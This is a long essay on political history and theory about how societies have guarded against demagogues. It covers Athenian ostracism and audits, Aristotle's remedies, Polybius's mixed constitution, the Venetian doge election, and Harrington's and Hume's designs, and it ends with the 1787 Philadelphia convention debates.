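Hyperbolus comes closest to the demagogue in the hostile sense. According to Plutarch, he pressed for an ostracism in about 416 BC, hoping to remove either Nicias, who wanted peace with Sparta, or Alcibiades, who wanted war. The two men combined their followers and had him exiled instead, and the Athenians were so disgusted that they never held another ostracism. Much of this is doubtful. Plutarch also reports a version in which Alcibiades made the bargain with someone else, and Thucydides, who lived through these years, mentions no bargain. He writes that the Athenians exiled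 Hyperbolus for his wickedness and the disgrace he brought on the city, not because they feared his power.

If Thucydides is right, the Athenians ostracized a bad leader who was not especially dangerous. Nicias and Alcibiades both stayed, and the city had still not chosen between their policies. In 415 BC it sent an expedition to Sicily and lost the whole force there.

### What was ostracism for?

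The *Constitution of the Athenians* explains the ostracism law as a precaution against another tyrant like Peisistratus. The first man the Athenians ostracised was one of his relatives. For three years they exiled friends of the tyrants, and after that anyone who seemed too powerful. Many modern historians reject this explanation, pointing out that Athens had separate laws against tyranny with much harsher penalties and that no fifth-century source explicitly connects tyranny with ostracism.

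The historian Sara Forsdyke argues in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (2005) that before the democracy, aristocratic factions regularly drove out their defeated rivals, who then found allies abroad, came back and drove out the victors. In the struggle just before Cleisthenes' reforms, a Spartan king expelled seven hundred Athenian families. Ostracism gave the decision to exile to the people and limited it to one man a year. The assembly voted every year on whether to hold an ostracism, and even when it decided not to, the vote reminded the upper class that the people held power.

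A reviewer of Forsdyke's book accepted most of this in 2006 but also defended the older explanation. The laws against tyranny applied only after someone had attempted it, and they were useless if he succeeded. Ostracism required no charge, so it could remove a man who was merely likely to try, which answers the objection about harsher laws. Preventing tyranny was probably one of several purposes of ostracism, and the *Constitution of the Athenians* implies that it soon stopped being the main one. Tridimas objects that Forsdyke pictures a united people facing the elite, whereas citizens backed different leaders. That weakens her account of what the yearly vote symbolised, but exiling one man was still a great improvement on exiling seven hundred families.

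Another explanation of ostracism draws on the Greek idea of honour. One voter wrote that his sherd was for Themistocles "on account of honour". Others reproached Megacles, a rich aristocrat, for breeding horses, or told the general Cimon to take his sister and go. The orator Demosthenes said that earlier Athenians had expelled Themistocles because he thought himself better than they were. On this view, ostracism restrained men who claimed more honour than their fellow citizens could accept and punished men like Hyperbolus, whose behaviour fell below what the city expected. This explains a wider range of surviving sherds than either tyranny or elite feuds. But it may be too broad, since almost any complaint about a politician can be described as a complaint about honour.

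#### Why the Athenians used it so seldom

Tridimas uses game theory to explain why Athens held so few ostracisms even though the assembly considered one every year. The assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism, and a larger second vote decided whom to exile. The citizen whose vote tips the balance in the assembly will probably not be decisive in the second vote, so he may start an ostracism and see the wrong man exiled.

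In the model, each type of leader has a position on a line from 0 to 1. A voter's loss is the square of the distance between his ideal position and the leader's. For example, leader A might be at 0.2, leader B at 0.8 and the decisive voter in the assembly at 0.3. While both leaders stay in Athens, Tridimas treats them as one composite leader, whose position is the average of theirs, weighted by how often each wins in the assembly. If each wins half the time, the composite is at 0.5.

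| Outcome | Leader the voter gets | Voter's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No ostracism | Composite at 0.5 | 0.04 |
| The city exiles B | A at 0.2 | 0.01 |
| The city exiles A | B at 0.8 | 0.25 |

Let *p* be the probability that the second vote exiles B. The voter's expected loss from an ostracism is then 0.01*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), which is less than 0.04 only if *p* is above 0.875. Although he prefers A, he will not vote for an ostracism unless he is nearly 90 percent sure that B will be exiled.

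The voter's caution depends on the assumption that two rivals together produce moderate policy. If A and B take turns getting their way instead, the voter's loss without an ostracism is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13, and he should vote for an ostracism whenever *p* is above one half. The model therefore explains restraint best where rivals produce compromises. A compromise would have been difficult in 482 BC, because half a fleet might have been little use against Persia, and the Athenians did hold an ostracism that year.

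### Aristotle's doubts

In the third book of *Politics*, Aristotle asks what a city should do with someone who far surpasses everyone else. He recalls how the tyrant Periander advised another tyrant, Thrasybulus, by saying nothing to his messenger and cutting down the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. Aristotle observes that oligarchies and democracies do the same to their leading men, and that good governments may need to do it too, just as a chorus-master will not admit a singer who is louder or better than the rest. He grants that the argument for ostracism rests on "a kind of political justice".

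Aristotle complained, however, that cities had used ostracism to serve a faction and not to protect the constitution. He also thought that a city might reasonably exile a man for excessive wealth or popularity, but that nobody would say it should exile him for outstanding virtue. He concluded that everyone should gladly obey a man of such virtue as king. An Athenian voter simply wrote a name and did not have to draw this distinction, so Aristides' reputation for justice could count against him as much as another man's wealth.

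In Book V Aristotle adds that it is much better to prevent anyone from becoming so powerful in the first place than to let it happen and then look for a cure. Salamanca discusses a more fundamental objection from the French liberal Benjamin Constant, who argued in an 1819 essay that nobody has the right to exile a citizen unless a regular court has convicted him under a law that sets exile as the penalty. Salamanca replies in part that ostracism was meant to end with the man's return as a reformed member of the community. Aristides did return, but Athens recalled him early because the Persians were coming, and there is little sign that his character had needed reform.

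### Checks on officials and speakers

Athenian officials, whether elected or chosen by lot, had to pass a scrutiny before taking office. The *Constitution of the Athenians* lists the questions for the nine archons, the city's traditional chief magistrates. The examiner asked each man who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family had its shrines and tombs, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and served on campaign. He then called witnesses and invited accusations. The jurors had to vote even if no one accused the candidate, because a dishonest man might have bought off his accusers.

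A scrutiny could keep out a foreigner, a tax evader or a man who had avoided military service, and an accuser could raise other matters. But none of its questions concerned ability, so an incompetent man from a respectable family would normally pass.

At the end of his term, every official submitted accounts to ten auditors, and a court heard the case. If the jurors convicted him of embezzlement or taking bribes, he paid ten times the sum. For three days afterwards, any citizen could bring a further complaint to an examiner, who sat opposite the statue of his tribe's hero during market hours. During officials' terms, the assembly also voted ten times a year on whether they were doing their duty, and a general who lost the vote went on trial.

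Audits were good at finding stolen money and probably deterred some theft, but they did nothing about a man who held no office and gave the assembly bad advice, which is how Aristotle's demagogue exercises his power.

Any citizen could use the prosecution for unlawful decrees against a demagogue who had proposed one, for example by putting a motion to the vote that the Council had not placed on the agenda. A court could cancel the decree and punish him. According to Cartwright, the penalty was a heavy fine, and three convictions barred a man from politics. The procedure let jurors over thirty reconsider the decree on another day, and it held a speaker responsible for advice that the people had accepted.

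This safeguard still depended on someone willing to prosecute, and a skilled orator could win over a jury as well as an assembly. A crowd could also stop a case from starting. In Xenophon's account of the proceedings after the battle of Arginusae, Euryptolemus tried to prosecute the man who had proposed judging all the generals together. The crowd shouted that it would be terrible if anyone stopped the people from doing what they wished. Euryptolemus withdrew after another speaker proposed judging him and his supporters by the same vote as the generals.

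After the civil war ended in 403 BC, the Athenians made their permanent laws harder to change. The assembly could start the process, but a separate board of lawmakers decided after hearing a defence of the existing law. Historians disagree about who sat on these boards, though the usual view is that members came from the citizens who had sworn the jurors' oath. A citizen could also prosecute anyone who proposed a new law that harmed the city's interests. A single rousing speech to the assembly could therefore no longer change a law, but politicians could still avoid these safeguards by using decrees in place of laws.

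These prosecutions became common as ostracism fell out of use, and some historians think they replaced it. Forsdyke doubts this was deliberate, since Athens never repealed the law on ostracism. The change helped accused politicians in one respect, because they now heard the charge and could answer it.

### Leaving it to chance

Selection by lot was the most thorough protection against persuasive candidates, because no speech can influence it. By the time of the *Constitution of the Athenians*, Athens filled nearly all its routine offices by lot, including the Council and the auditors. It elected its military officers and a few others, among them the military treasurer and the superintendent of springs. A man could hold most civilian posts only once, but he could be a general as often as the people elected him, and they elected Pericles fifteen years running. Athens used the lot for posts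 where it thought ordinary ability was enough, but left its most powerful elected office open to anyone who could keep the voters' favour.

Drawing lots could also be a remedy for partisanship. Aristotle reports that the city of Heraea began choosing its magistrates by lot instead of election because voters kept choosing their own partisans. A lottery does not select the best candidate, but Heraea may have lost very little, since its voters had apparently not been trying to do so either. Choosing generals this way would be reckless, because Aristotle puts skill first in a general and a draw among all the citizens would nearly always miss the few men who have it.

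### Can the people judge?

Aristotle did not conclude that cities should give up elections. In Book III, chapter 11 of the *Politics*, he argues that ordinary people, none of them outstanding, may judge better together than a few good men. Each has some share of virtue and good sense, and when they meet they become like one person with many feet, hands and senses. He compares this to a feast, which is better when many people contribute than when one man pays for it. He adds that the public judges music and poetry better than any single critic, because different people understand different parts of a work.

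Aristotle thought it dangerous to give poor citizens the great offices, because their folly would lead them into mistakes and their dishonesty into crimes. He thought it was also dangerous to exclude them completely, since the city would then be full of enemies. He approved of the arrangement he attributed to Solon, an early Athenian lawgiver, under which the people elected officials and called them to account but did not hold office individually.

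Aristotle knew that letting the people elect and audit officials invited an objection. If doctors should answer to other doctors, and people who know geometry should choose a geometer, then the public should do neither. He replied that the people as a body judge as well as experts or better, provided they are not utterly degraded. He added that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. A resident judges a house better than its builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

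The example of the house is a good argument for audits but a much weaker one for elections. The owner judges the house after living in it, whereas a citizen voting for a new general is more like someone hiring a builder based on the builder's own description of his work, which favors persuasive builders. The comparison does extend to re-election, since voters by then have some experience of the general. Even so, a city can enjoy a popular policy for years before its harm becomes apparent, just as a house can be comfortable for years while its foundations rot.

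Another difficulty with the feast analogy is that a shared feast is better only if the guests bring different dishes. People's mistakes tend to cancel out when they err in different directions, but add up when a speaker has moved them all the same way. Aristotle considers something close to this a few chapters later, where he compares the many to a large quantity of water, which is harder to spoil than a little. He says that one man may be overcome by anger, but that a great number would hardly all lose their tempers at once. An assembly listening to a demagogue might, and the Athenians seem to have done so after Arginusae.

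Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, reads the core of the argument as a claim about the citizen-soldiers who govern in a moderate constitution, not about crowds in general. Aristotle himself says that it cannot hold for every multitude, since it would then apply to animals. Hatzistavrou thinks Aristotle is comparing the citizen-soldiers with the best soldiers among them, not with men of perfect virtue. On this reading, the many have less understanding than the best but more experience between them. Their advantage comes from adding up separate judgments based on that experience, not from public debate. If this is right, Aristotle's argument gives little support to an assembly that decides after a string of speeches. It would better suit a vote like ostracism, where each citizen wrote his own ballot, although the campaign with the 190 sherds suggests that even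 those judgments were not always separate.

Hatzistavrou also notices that Aristotle's comparisons conflict. Later in the same chapter, Aristotle likens the people to coarse food, which becomes more wholesome when mixed with a little pure food. In this comparison the many need help from their betters, but in the feast comparison they don't. The second comparison fits Aristotle's proposal better, because under Solon's arrangement the people chose and judged officials who came mainly from the richer classes.

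Aristotle's case for popular judgment also requires that the people never act against the law and that they decide only what the law has to leave open. It therefore does not cover the lawless democracy he describes in Book IV.

### Aristotle's remedies

A city whose people elect their officials can still limit what a man gains by winning them over, and most of the remedies in Book V do this. Aristotle begins with obedience to law, above all in small matters, because small breaches ruin a state just as small expenses eat up a fortune.

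Aristotle's best illustration comes from Thurii, a Greek city in southern Italy, where a general could not be re-elected for five years. Some young men who were popular with the soldiers wanted to abolish this law, knowing that the people would gladly keep electing them. The councillors meant to resist but gave way, believing that nothing else would change. Other changes followed which they could not stop, and the revolutionaries eventually set up a narrow oligarchy. Term limits are evidently hardest to defend when a popular man wants to remove them, although that is when the city most needs them.

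Short terms work on the same principle. Aristotle says they are meant to stop would-be tyrants, who are either the leading men of the state, which in a democracy means the demagogues, or men who have long held great offices. The drawback is lost experience, since a rule that removes a dangerous general after a year also removes a good one. The Athenians evidently thought this loss too great in war.

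Aristotle advises cities to give moderate honours over a long period rather than great ones all at once, because prosperity spoils some people's character. If a city has already given someone too many, he says it should withdraw them gradually. He does not explain why, but a man who loses all his honours at once has a strong motive for revolution and may still have the followers to attempt one.

Aristotle put the most weight on preventing officials from profiting from office. He thought ordinary people did not much mind being left out of office but were furious if they believed their rulers were stealing. He wanted officials to hand over public funds in front of the whole citizen body and to deposit copies of the accounts with the tribes and other associations. If office brought no profit, the poor would prefer to get on with their own work and the rich would serve. This would satisfy both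 the democrats, who wanted everyone to be eligible, and the notables, who wanted to govern.

Public accounts would make it harder for a demagogue to enrich himself or to accuse honest officials of theft. The rest of the proposal in effect selects officials by wealth. It keeps out able men who cannot afford to serve, and it does not stop a rich demagogue. Athens instead paid citizens for public service.

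Aristotle proposes two further remedies for the conflict between rich and poor that demagogues exploit. A democracy should leave the property and incomes of the rich alone, and should even stop them from spending money on useless public services such as choruses and torch races. It should also enlarge the middle class, since revolutions break out when rich and poor are evenly matched and few people are in between. If Aristotle was right that popular leaders rise by attacking the rich, these measures address the cause of demagoguery more directly than any rule about offices. But they are slow, and he gives much less detail about how a democracy would carry them out.

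Aristotle also writes that a ruler who cares for the constitution should "invent terrors" and make distant dangers seem near, so that the citizens stay alert. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of his list. Dionysius of Syracuse rose to power partly on his fellow citizens' fear of Carthage, and citizens used to false alarms from loyal leaders would find it harder to recognise one from a demagogue.

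Election by separate tribes is the only one of these remedies that changes who chooses the officials. Aristotle calls it a more or less complete cure for the competition for popular favour that ends by setting the people above the laws, but he does not explain why. Perhaps he thought that a man who wanted to fill the offices with his friends could win over a single crowd with one speech, but would have to win in every tribe if the tribes voted separately. Perhaps he also expected tribesmen to know their candidates personally. At Athens they often would not have, because Cleisthenes had deliberately formed each tribe from three separate areas, one around the city, one on the coast and one inland.

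Athenian practice gives the proposal little support, although smaller groups may be harder for an orator to sway all at once. The city at first chose one general from each tribe, but by the time of the *Constitution of the Athenians* it chose all ten from the whole citizen body. It also once divided some of the posts it filled by lot among the demes, the local communities within the tribes, but took most of these posts back because the demes were selling them.

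## Mixed government and layered elections from Polybius to Hume

Most of Aristotle's remedies limit what a leader can do once the people have chosen him. Later cities and writers gradually turned to changing how leaders were chosen. In *The Histories*, written in the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius still relied on dividing power among bodies that could stop one another. In 1268 the Venetians began electing their head of state through a series of small committees. In *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume designed a republic whose ordinary voters would choose only the lowest representatives.

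### Polybius on Rome

Polybius wanted to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in less than fifty-three years, and he gave most of the credit to its constitution. He thought every simple form of government has a built-in vice that corrupts it, as rust corrupts iron. Kingship turns into tyranny, and the noblest citizens overthrow it and found an aristocracy. Aristocracy turns into oligarchy, which the people replace with a democracy. Democracy turns into mob rule, which lasts until the mob finds a master and the cycle begins again.

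The decline begins under the heirs, who never suffered the abuses their fathers or grandfathers ended. In a democracy, the founders' grandchildren take equality for granted. Rich men who cannot win office on their merits spend their fortunes on gifts to the people, who learn to live at others' expense. A bold leader too poor to hold office then unites the people, and they kill, banish and plunder. The first corrupters in this account are rich, whereas Aristotle's demagogues usually start by attacking the rich.

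Polybius's remedy was a mixed constitution, which divides power among the one, the few and the many. He credited Sparta's to a single lawgiver, Lycurgus, and thought the Romans had developed theirs by learning from disasters.

| Part of the government | What it controlled | How the others could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The two consuls | Armies in the field and the daily business of the city | The Senate voted their supplies and could replace them after a year; the people ratified their treaties and heard their accounts |
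| The Senate | The treasury, embassies and investigations of serious crimes in Italy | The people had to confirm its inquiries into capital crimes; a single tribune, an officer who represented the common people, could block its decisions |
| The people | Elections, laws, capital trials, and war and peace | The Senate oversaw the public contracts many of them depended on, and senators judged the larger civil cases; the consuls commanded them in war |

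Polybius expected Rome's constitution to decay despite this arrangement, though readers often credit him with claiming that it halted the cycle. He does say that if one part reached for supremacy, the others would check it and everything would stay as it was. But he also says that a change for the worse is "sure to follow some day". Once Rome had no rivals left, he predicts, competition for office would become fiercer. Ambitious men would flatter the people, who would then refuse to obey the ruling class or even to be its equals. The result would be mob rule under the name of free democracy.

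Walbank's *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* reports Zancan's view that the cycle of constitutions and the mixed constitution are inconsistent theories, which Polybius took from earlier writers and never reconciled. They are consistent if mixing only slows the decay, and Polybius says of Sparta only that it kept its liberty longer than any other state on record. His treatment of prosperity is harder to defend. He says in one passage that the checks restrain citizens whom prosperity and flattery have made overbearing, but in another that prosperity and flattery ruin the state. Perhaps the difference is that his checks stop one part of the government from overpowering another, whereas a flatterer works within a single part by winning over the voters.

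### The Gracchi and Caesar

Polybius probably wrote most of this before 133 BC, when the tribune Tiberius Gracchus tested it. Tiberius proposed to enforce an old limit on how much public land one man could occupy and give the surplus to poor citizens. He took the bill to the popular assembly without the Senate's approval, which custom required. When another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed it, Tiberius had the assembly vote Octavius out of office. According to Plutarch, he argued that a tribune who worked against the people had forfeited his position. Polybius himself had written that tribunes must always do what the people decide. On that principle, the veto was a much stronger check on the Senate than on a man the people were following.

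Tiberius then stood for a second term, and a group of senators and their supporters clubbed him to death. His brother Gaius, tribune in 123 and 122 BC, sold citizens cheap grain and took the juries in extortion trials away from the senators. In response, the Senate's allies backed a rival tribune, Livius Drusus, who made larger promises than Gaius. Gaius died in 121 BC while a consul's forces were hunting down his followers.

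It is doubtful whether the Gracchi were demagogues in the hostile sense. Many poor citizens lacked land, and Tiberius's land commission went on working after his death. But whether he was a dangerous man or a reformer, the episode counts against the Roman checks, which neither stopped him by lawful means nor produced a compromise. The few, whose judgment was supposed to steady the people, used a flatterer of their own and then murder.

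Julius Caesar is the more serious case, because he brought the republic close to its end. He rose through ordinary elections and borrowed enormous sums to entertain the voters, much as Polybius had predicted of ambitious men. As consul in 59 BC he carried a land law against the opposition of his fellow consul, Bibulus, whom a crowd drove out of the forum. The assembly then gave him a five-year military command, which a later law extended. Polybius had expected the Senate to control generals by withholding supplies or replacing them after a year. But a law fixed Caesar's term, and he could pay his soldiers from the plunder of Gaul. When the Senate told him to give up his army in 49 BC, he invaded Italy, claiming among other things to defend the rights of the tribunes. He was dictator for life when a group of senators killed him in 44 BC.

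Caesar, an orator and a general who had held a great command for years, was an exception to Aristotle's view that popular leaders no longer knew enough about war to seize power. Rome's history supports Polybius's more modest claim that mixing powers delays decay. The republic survived for about 150 years after the war with Hannibal, when Polybius thought its constitution was at its best. It ended in civil wars between generals, not in the mob rule he had forecast. The empire had given those generals their armies and their money, so a state with the same checks and fewer conquests might have lasted longer.

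Roman voters elected both Tiberius Gracchus and Caesar directly, and Rome's checks on such men applied only after they took office. Venice built checks into the election itself.

### Electing the doge

The doge, Venice's head of state, served for life. Until 1172 a popular assembly elected him. After a doge was assassinated that year, the choice passed to eleven electors appointed by the Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs. According to *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019), the Venetians spent almost a century adjusting this indirect election. They settled on a procedure in 1268 and kept it, with minor changes, until the republic fell in 1797.

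| Round | Method | Result | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, among council members aged thirty or over | 30 men | |
| 2 | Lot, among the 30 | 9 men | |
| 3 | The 9 vote | 40 men | 7 of 9 for each |
| 4 | Lot, among the 40 | 12 men | |
| 5 | The 12 vote | 25 men | 9 of 12 for each |
| 6 | Lot, among the 25 | 9 men | |
| 7 | The 9 vote | 45 men | 7 of 9 for each |
| 8 | Lot, among the 45 | 11 men | |
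| 9 | The 11 vote | 41 men | 9 of 11 for each |
| 10 | The 41 vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the lots in the 1268 election as balls of wax, some with a slip of parchment inside. From the fourth round on, an eleven-year-old child drew them from a hat.

Molinari thinks the procedure was designed to stop a family or clique from installing its own candidate. Anyone trying to buy the election could not know whose votes to buy until the ninth round, when the forty-one electors were chosen. By then the electors were shut up in a wing of the palace with the windows boarded over. No family could have two members on the same committee, and campaigning was a crime against the state.

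Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, worked out how well the Venetian procedure resists bribery. They assume two factions whose members never change sides. If both are reasonably large, a faction's chance of winning depends on how many of the nine men left after the second round belong to it. With seven or more, it is certain to win. With five it wins about 61 percent of the time, with four 39 percent and with three 20 percent, and with two or fewer it cannot win.

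By these figures, a briber who controlled 60 percent of a large council would get his man elected only about two times in three, whereas he would be certain to win a simple majority vote. But a briber with 30 percent would succeed about 19 percent of the time, when a majority vote would have given him no chance. The procedure therefore protected against a faction already strong enough to win, but added some risk from weaker ones. That was a sensible trade-off for oligarchs who feared that one house might make the office hereditary.

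The rules did nothing to open the office to new families. Mowbray and Gollmann count 75 doges elected under them, 70 of whom came from families that already had seats on the council in 1297. The first, Lorenzo Tiepolo, was the son of an earlier doge. The rules also could not prevent scheming among the final forty-one. In 1423 Francesco Foscari jumped from 17 votes in one ballot to 26 in the next. His supporters had allegedly voted for a man nobody wanted, to tempt others into backing Foscari, and then all switched to Foscari at once.

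No round tested a candidate's ability either. Mowbray and Gollmann also ran a computer experiment in which each council member had a random list of ten preferred candidates. For each of three sets of lists, they repeated the election 10,000 times, varying only the lots, and one candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 of the elections. The procedure had magnified a small initial advantage in popularity with the council. This might help a divided council to find a compromise, but the council could still be as wrong as a crowd about who would govern well.

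Venice's long stability is weak evidence for its voting system, because strict laws also limited what a doge could do. Genoa adopted a similarly elaborate mix of votes and lots in 1528, and Molinari, in *Much ado about nothing*, finds that it was heavily biased and could not bring harmony to the nobility. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that much of the Venetian complexity was for show, since seven rounds would have produced almost the same odds as ten. They think it was still useful because it let rival families demonstrate to one another that they would accept the result.

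### Harrington's two assemblies

The English writer James Harrington admired Venice and borrowed its ballot for the imaginary republic, modelled on England, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He contrasts the demagogue's maxim that good men will make good laws with the legislator's maxim that good "orders", meaning institutions, will make good men. Harrington distrusted the demagogue's maxim because men commonly change once they have the power to do as they like.

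Harrington based his main institution on the example of two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the first girl cuts evenly out of self-interest. In lawmaking, a senate debates and proposes, which corresponds to cutting, and a larger assembly chooses by accepting or rejecting the proposal. If the senate also decided, it would keep the whole cake. Harrington thought the few have the wisdom to frame a law, but only a body representing the whole people shares the public's interest in the result.

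In Harrington's detailed plan, voters in about 10,000 parishes choose deputies, who take part in further elections at higher levels. The popular assembly has 1,050 members, not counting those for the provinces. The government publishes each bill six weeks before the vote, and nobody may canvass for or against it. The members then vote yes, no or undecided without debating the bill, so a demagogue like Cleon would have had no chance to speak even if he had been elected to the assembly. If most members are undecided, the senate has to debate the matter again.

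Senators, however, explain each proposal before the vote, and one of them lectures the assembly every Tuesday when business allows. Under the plan, almost all attempts to persuade the assembly come from the senate. The comparison with the cake also assumes that the chooser can see which piece is larger. The effects of a law on taxes or trade may not appear for years, so an assembly that hears only the senate's account may accept a very uneven division.

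Harrington's account of how people recognise wisdom has a similar difficulty. He says that about six of any twenty men will be wiser than the rest and form a "natural aristocracy" based on talent rather than title. The other fourteen discover who the six are by listening to them argue. But an assembly discovers good speakers in the same way, so the fourteen might easily mistake a persuasive fool for one of the six.

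Harrington blamed Rome's fall on its hereditary nobility, whose interests were permanently opposed to the people's, and on its failure to limit large estates. On his account, the Gracchi were trying to correct a real problem, and the nobles destroyed the republic by resisting the remedy. In Oceana, his model republic, senators are elected and serve limited terms. Hume thought Oceana the only valuable model of a republic yet offered to the public, but he objected that its senate could block any proposal before the people saw it. Hume wrote that a king with that power over Parliament would be an absolute monarch.

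### Hume's ten thousand parishes

Hume published his own plan at the end of *Political Discourses* and kept it last when he later collected his essays. *How ‘To Refine the Democracy’* (2016) takes this placement as a sign of how much the plan mattered to him, and connects the plan with his search for ways to keep political factions from becoming dangerous.

Hume divides Great Britain and Ireland into 100 counties of 100 parishes each. Every year the voters of each parish elect one representative by ballot, for a total of 10,000. Two days later, the hundred representatives of each county meet and choose ten magistrates and one senator from among themselves. Senators also have the authority of magistrates, so there are 1,100 magistrates, including the 100 senators.

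| Body | Number | Who chooses it | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | 10,000 | Property-owning voters in each parish | Pass or reject laws, voting county by county |
| Magistrates | 1,100, including the senators | The representatives of each county | Try crimes with a jury, appoint revenue officers, decide lesser laws |
| Senators | 100 | The representatives of each county | Debate new laws first, conduct foreign policy, fill the highest offices |

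Unlike Harrington's senate, Hume's cannot keep a proposal from reaching a vote. If ten senators insist, a bill the senate has rejected still goes to the counties, and any five counties together can force a vote on a bill of their own.

Hume's plan assumes that ordinary people can judge a man well enough if his rank and home are close to their own. In their own parish they will probably choose the best representative, or nearly the best. But they are "wholly unfit" to fill the higher offices, because their ignorance allows the "grandees", the great men of the country, to deceive them. His voters are not especially poor, since a rural voter needs land worth £20 a year, ten times what an English county then required.

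#### Why the people never meet

Like Harrington, Hume thought that a large assembly could not debate without falling into disorder. But if the people only vote, the senate decides what they vote on, so Hume proposed letting them debate in a hundred separate places. He argued that in a crowd, an absurd idea spreads from one member to the next until everybody has it, but that if the crowd is divided, good sense will prevail even among men of middling ability.

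A speaker who wanted to carry a law would need a majority in 51 counties and could not address them all at once. But he would need fewer supporters than in a single assembly, because 51 votes in each of 51 counties come to 2,601, about a quarter of the representatives. The scheme therefore protects better against a sudden wave of feeling than against a patient, well-organised minority. Separating the counties also keeps good arguments from spreading along with bad ones, although the senate may send its reasons to every representative, who must have them eight days before the vote. If those reasons were misleading, they would mislead all hundred counties at once.

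Hume also rejected the common opinion that a republic has to be small. A large one has room "to refine the democracy" through successive elections, and its parts are too far apart for intrigue or passion to rush them into a bad decision, an idea that James Madison later developed. But Hume also warned that people spread across a large country find it hard to agree on a plan of free government and easy to revere a single person, who may use their favour to seize power. In his republic, that person could not gain power through a national election, because no office depends on a vote of the whole people.

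#### The court of competitors

If the runner-up for senator in a county wins more than a third of the representatives' votes, he may not hold public office for a year, but he joins what Hume calls the court of competitors. This court can inspect the public accounts and accuse anyone before the senate. If the senate acquits the accused, the court can appeal to the counties, which choose 300 men, none of them senators, to try him again.

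Hume relies on recently defeated candidates to watch the men who beat them, whose places they still want, whereas Athens had relied on any citizen willing to prosecute. These candidates have an obvious motive to make false accusations, but they cannot convict anybody, so the harm would mostly be wasted time.

The threshold of a third is a more serious weakness. If a candidate for senator wins 67 of his county's 100 votes, no rival can have more than 33, and the county sends nobody to the court. If most counties had landslides in the same year, the court would be almost empty, and Hume accepts that it may sometimes have no members at all. Yet the republic would most need somebody to examine popular men in a year when they sweep the elections. Senators would still face election every year, and any twenty counties could still vote to exclude a man from public office for a year.

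#### Neighbours and statesmen

Suppose a parish elects a miller who pays his debts and settles quarrels fairly. His neighbours have watched him for twenty years, and a stranger with a fine speech would have trouble displacing him, so Hume's premise is plausible to that extent. But within two days the miller has to help choose which of a hundred representatives should sit in a senate that makes war and peace. His neighbours have never seen him judge a statesman, and his honesty in business tells them very little about whether he can.

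Hume could reply that the miller has to judge only other landowners from his own county, not a distant minister. He is closer to them in rank and residence than most voters are to a national leader, and if the parishes re-elect their members, he will come to know them through the county's business. In the first year, though, he might be choosing among strangers based on what they say in the county town. He would then be much like a citizen in the Athenian assembly, except that the audience is smaller and probably better educated. If he chose well, that might owe more to his education than to the layers of election. The parish elections also limit the county's choice, since it can make senators only of men whom some parish has already elected.

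In Hume's proposed senate, nobody could hold an office until he had sat for four years, or reach the higher offices except through the lower. By then his colleagues would have seen him do similar work, which is much better evidence of competence than his reputation in a parish. But they are also the people most likely to form a clique with him, and Hume thought senators acting in combination were more dangerous than a divided senate.

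## Madison's argument that representation refines public views

Thirty-five years after Hume published his plan, a convention met in Philadelphia to design a real republic of similar size. James Madison, a delegate from Virginia, came with a theory of what had gone wrong in the American states and how a larger republic could correct it. Part of the theory relies on representatives who judge better than the people who elect them, but most of it would work even if they did not.

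### Debtors, creditors and Shays's Rebellion

A depression followed the war of independence, and many farmers could not pay their taxes or debts. According to *Paper Money* (2023), by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, every state fought over relief between 1784 and 1786, and no issue of the decade aroused more debate than paper money. Debtors wanted it because they could repay their loans in notes worth less than the money they had borrowed. Seven states issued it in 1786, the magazine *Financial History* (2015) reports. Rhode Island went furthest, forcing creditors to accept the notes for nearly all debts and at first denying a jury to anyone who refused. The notes had lost 90 percent of their value by 1789, according to the Newman Numismatic Portal.

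Massachusetts took the opposite course, imposing heavy taxes and keeping to hard money to pay the costs of the war. Farmers in western Massachusetts, who were losing their land, tried to close the courts that ordered foreclosures. In late January 1787 a force associated with Daniel Shays attacked the federal arsenal at Springfield. The Colonial Society of Massachusetts notes that the state put down the uprising easily. According to a Macmillan history textbook, voters then turned out James Bowdoin, the governor who had suppressed it.

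Both episodes alarmed men of property, but in Rhode Island a majority used its votes at its creditors' expense, while in Massachusetts debtors took up arms against a government that had refused to help them. A legislature better insulated from popular pressure might have blocked Rhode Island's law, but it might also have provoked more uprisings like Shays's Rebellion.

### The speeches of 31 May

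On 31 May 1787 the convention considered whether the people should elect the lower house of the new legislature. Teaching American History's *Thursday, May 31* reproduces Madison's notes of the debate. Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted the state legislatures to choose, saying the people lacked information and were "constantly liable to be misled". Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts blamed the country's troubles on "the excess of democracy". He called the people "the dupes of pretended patriots", though he did not think they lacked virtue. He said scheming men in his state misled them daily with false reports that nobody on the spot could refute. Later that day, Edmund Randolph of Virginia traced the same troubles to "the turbulence and follies of democracy", which he hoped to check with a senate small enough to escape the passions of large assemblies.

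Gerry was describing demagogues in the hostile sense, and his explanation is only partly convincing. One of his examples was a popular demand to cut officials' salaries, which false reports could well have encouraged. But farmers facing foreclosure knew from their own experience that they were losing their farms.

George Mason of Virginia agreed that the states had been too democratic, but he feared the convention would go to the opposite extreme. He reminded the delegates that within a few years some of their descendants would belong to the lowest classes. James Wilson of Pennsylvania said that state officials had resisted federal measures much more than the people had. If he was right, Sherman's plan would have given the choice of representatives to the officials responsible for much of the resistance.

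Madison favoured refining the people's choices by "successive filtrations", but only for the upper house, the executive and the judges, and he thought the method "might be pushed too far". If the state legislatures chose the lower house, the lower house chose the upper, the two together chose the executive, and the executive appointed lesser officials, those officials would be five choices away from the voters. Madison thought rulers selected this way would feel too little sympathy with the voters, and that the government would be more stable if it rested directly on the people. Six states voted for popular election of the lower house and two against, with two divided.

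### Deceived voters and self-interested ones

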